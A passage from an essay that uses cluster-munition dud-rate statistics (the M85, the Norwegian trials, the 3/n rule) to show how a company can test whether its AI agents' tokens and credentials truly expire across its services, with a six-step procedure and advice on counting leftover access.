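The figures that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted in 1999 are less well supported. One mine expiring late out of 32,000 supports a failure rate below about 0.015 percent, slightly worse than the 0.01 percent the Committee quoted. Supporting its figure for self-deactivation, one failure in a million, would take three million trials without a failure, more than the 2.2 million mines that US forces took to the Gulf War. That figure probably came from a calculation that left out shared faults.

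The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. The M85's manufacturer claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which counts only duds that have armed. Supporting that claim would take 4,992 trials with no failures, or 7,905 with one. The Norwegian trial had nine armed duds in 9,408, or about 0.1 percent. Counting only armed duds is also unsafe, because unarmed ones can explode. When Norwegian researchers tumbled 93 unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough transport, 18 exploded, although the researchers had expected none to.

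The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials. The 9,408 bomblets came from 192 shells, and those in the same shell shared a launch, weather and patch of ground. If a launch damages several bomblets in one shell, their failures are not independent, and the test provides less evidence than 9,408 independent trials would.

### A test for an agent's credentials

Expiry is easier to test in software than in munitions because the test doesn't destroy what it tests. GICHD similarly notes that a fuze manufacturer can check every electronic circuit but can fire only a sample of mechanical fuzes. A company can test every service that accepts its agents' tokens and repeat the test the next day.

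But the company must count the services it has tested, rather than the tokens it has sent. Sending 3,000 expired tokens to one service is close to repeating a single trial 3,000 times, since the same code will usually give the same result. If the company has 400 services and tests 60 at random without a failure, the 3/*n* rule allows a failure rate of up to 5 percent, or about 20 faulty services, so it should test all 400.

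The tests need a user account with harmless data and real tokens from the company's own issuer. They can then proceed as follows:

1. **Present an expired token to every verifier.** Use a five-minute token successfully, wait until its expiry time and the permitted clock tolerance have passed, and send the same request again. The evidence is an acceptance followed by a refusal, with the time and reason for each. A refusal alone proves little, because the service may have rejected the token for naming the wrong audience. Repeat the test through older versions of the service and its internal addresses, which may use different code.

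2. **Shift the clocks.** On a test copy of each verifier, set the clock ten minutes slow. With one minute of tolerance, the five-minute token should work for 16 minutes and then stop. This gives a measured maximum for how long a token can really last. If the token works for 20 minutes, the service has a tolerance that nobody has recorded. Also restart the copy from an image saved the day before, to see whether its clock returns to the old time and it accepts yesterday's tokens.

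3. **Cut off the issuer.** Block the agent's connection to it first. The evidence is the time between the cut and the agent's last successful request, which should be no longer than the token had left plus tolerance. Then block the verifier's connection instead, and check that it doesn't start accepting tokens it would normally refuse. This cut has to outlast any stored data. If the verifier keeps the issuer's public keys for a day, a ten-minute test can't show what it does in hour 25.

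4. **Retire a signing key.** Create a key for the test, sign a token that is valid for a week, withdraw the key, and keep presenting the token. It must still be in date, or expiry will cause the refusal and the backup will go untested, as it mostly did on the Norwegian gravel. The evidence is the delay between withdrawal and the last acceptance at each service. List the age of every other key that verifiers still trust, too. The one behind the 2023 Microsoft intrusion was seven years old.

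5. **Check derived permissions.** Give a test agent a 15-minute token and let it open a session, schedule a harmless job, exchange its token just before the deadline and try to create a key. Start one slow operation in the last second. The evidence is a refusal from the service where each action would take effect, or a record of how long the action remained possible.

6. **Count what is still live in production.** The first five steps test known mechanisms under chosen conditions. This one gives the failure rate in actual use.

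The company should check which services failed both step 1 and step 4. Suppose 10 of the 400 services accept expired tokens and 20 accept tokens signed with a retired key. All 10 could be among the 20, which would leave them with no working backup, because a service that trusts an old login without checking the token again will miss both the expiry date and the retired key. Multiplying the two rates gives an average of only half a service with both faults, but that assumes the faults are independent.

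### Counting after the deadline

Israel had not released its firing records, but King and colleagues could still count duds because they searched the ground. Their clearance team also looked below the surface, and at CBU 804 it found one dud buried five centimetres deep. Similarly, a company should check each service for credentials that are still active, and not rely only on the issuer's list of those that should have expired.

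For each service, the company exports the active sessions, scheduled jobs, queued operations and keys, then matches each one to the grant it came from. Anything whose grant has ended, or that matches no grant, needs investigating. A separate program uses its own clock to record the time of every accepted request, then compares that time with the expiry time in the request's token. If the program used the verifier's clock and that clock ran slow, it would miss requests that the verifier had accepted after expiry.

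Suppose 40,000 grants end in a month, and 60 of them still allow some access a day after their deadlines. The failure rate is 0.15 percent. If 54 of the 60 involve sessions at the same database, the company has one fault to fix rather than 54, and the other six need a closer look. The company should report the failure rate for each service as well as the average, just as a gunner needs the M85's failure rate for the charge he will fire.

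A low count can also come from a poor search. To check this, someone outside the team that runs the search can plant 20 harmless expired grants, each with a session or job still running. If the search finds only 15, it is missing about a quarter of the live leftovers, and the true number in that month is probably nearer 80 than 60. The test is useful only if the planted grants resemble real ones, so some should be at services the issuer doesn't control.

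A vendor's test report should include the same details: which services and software versions the vendor tested, how many trials it ran, what it counted as a failure, and what happened in each failed case. King and colleagues found that most manufacturers and states would not publish these details for cluster munitions. A customer can at least run steps 1 and 5 on the vendor's service before signing a contract.

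Munitions deteriorate in storage, but a software test result can become outdated in an afternoon if an engineer installs a new version of a verifier that omits the time check. The company should repeat step 1 automatically every day and after every change to a verifier, which should catch any update that breaks the check. Steps 2 to 5 take more work and can disrupt services, so repeating them every few months may be enough, with an extra round whenever a new kind of service starts accepting the agents' tokens.
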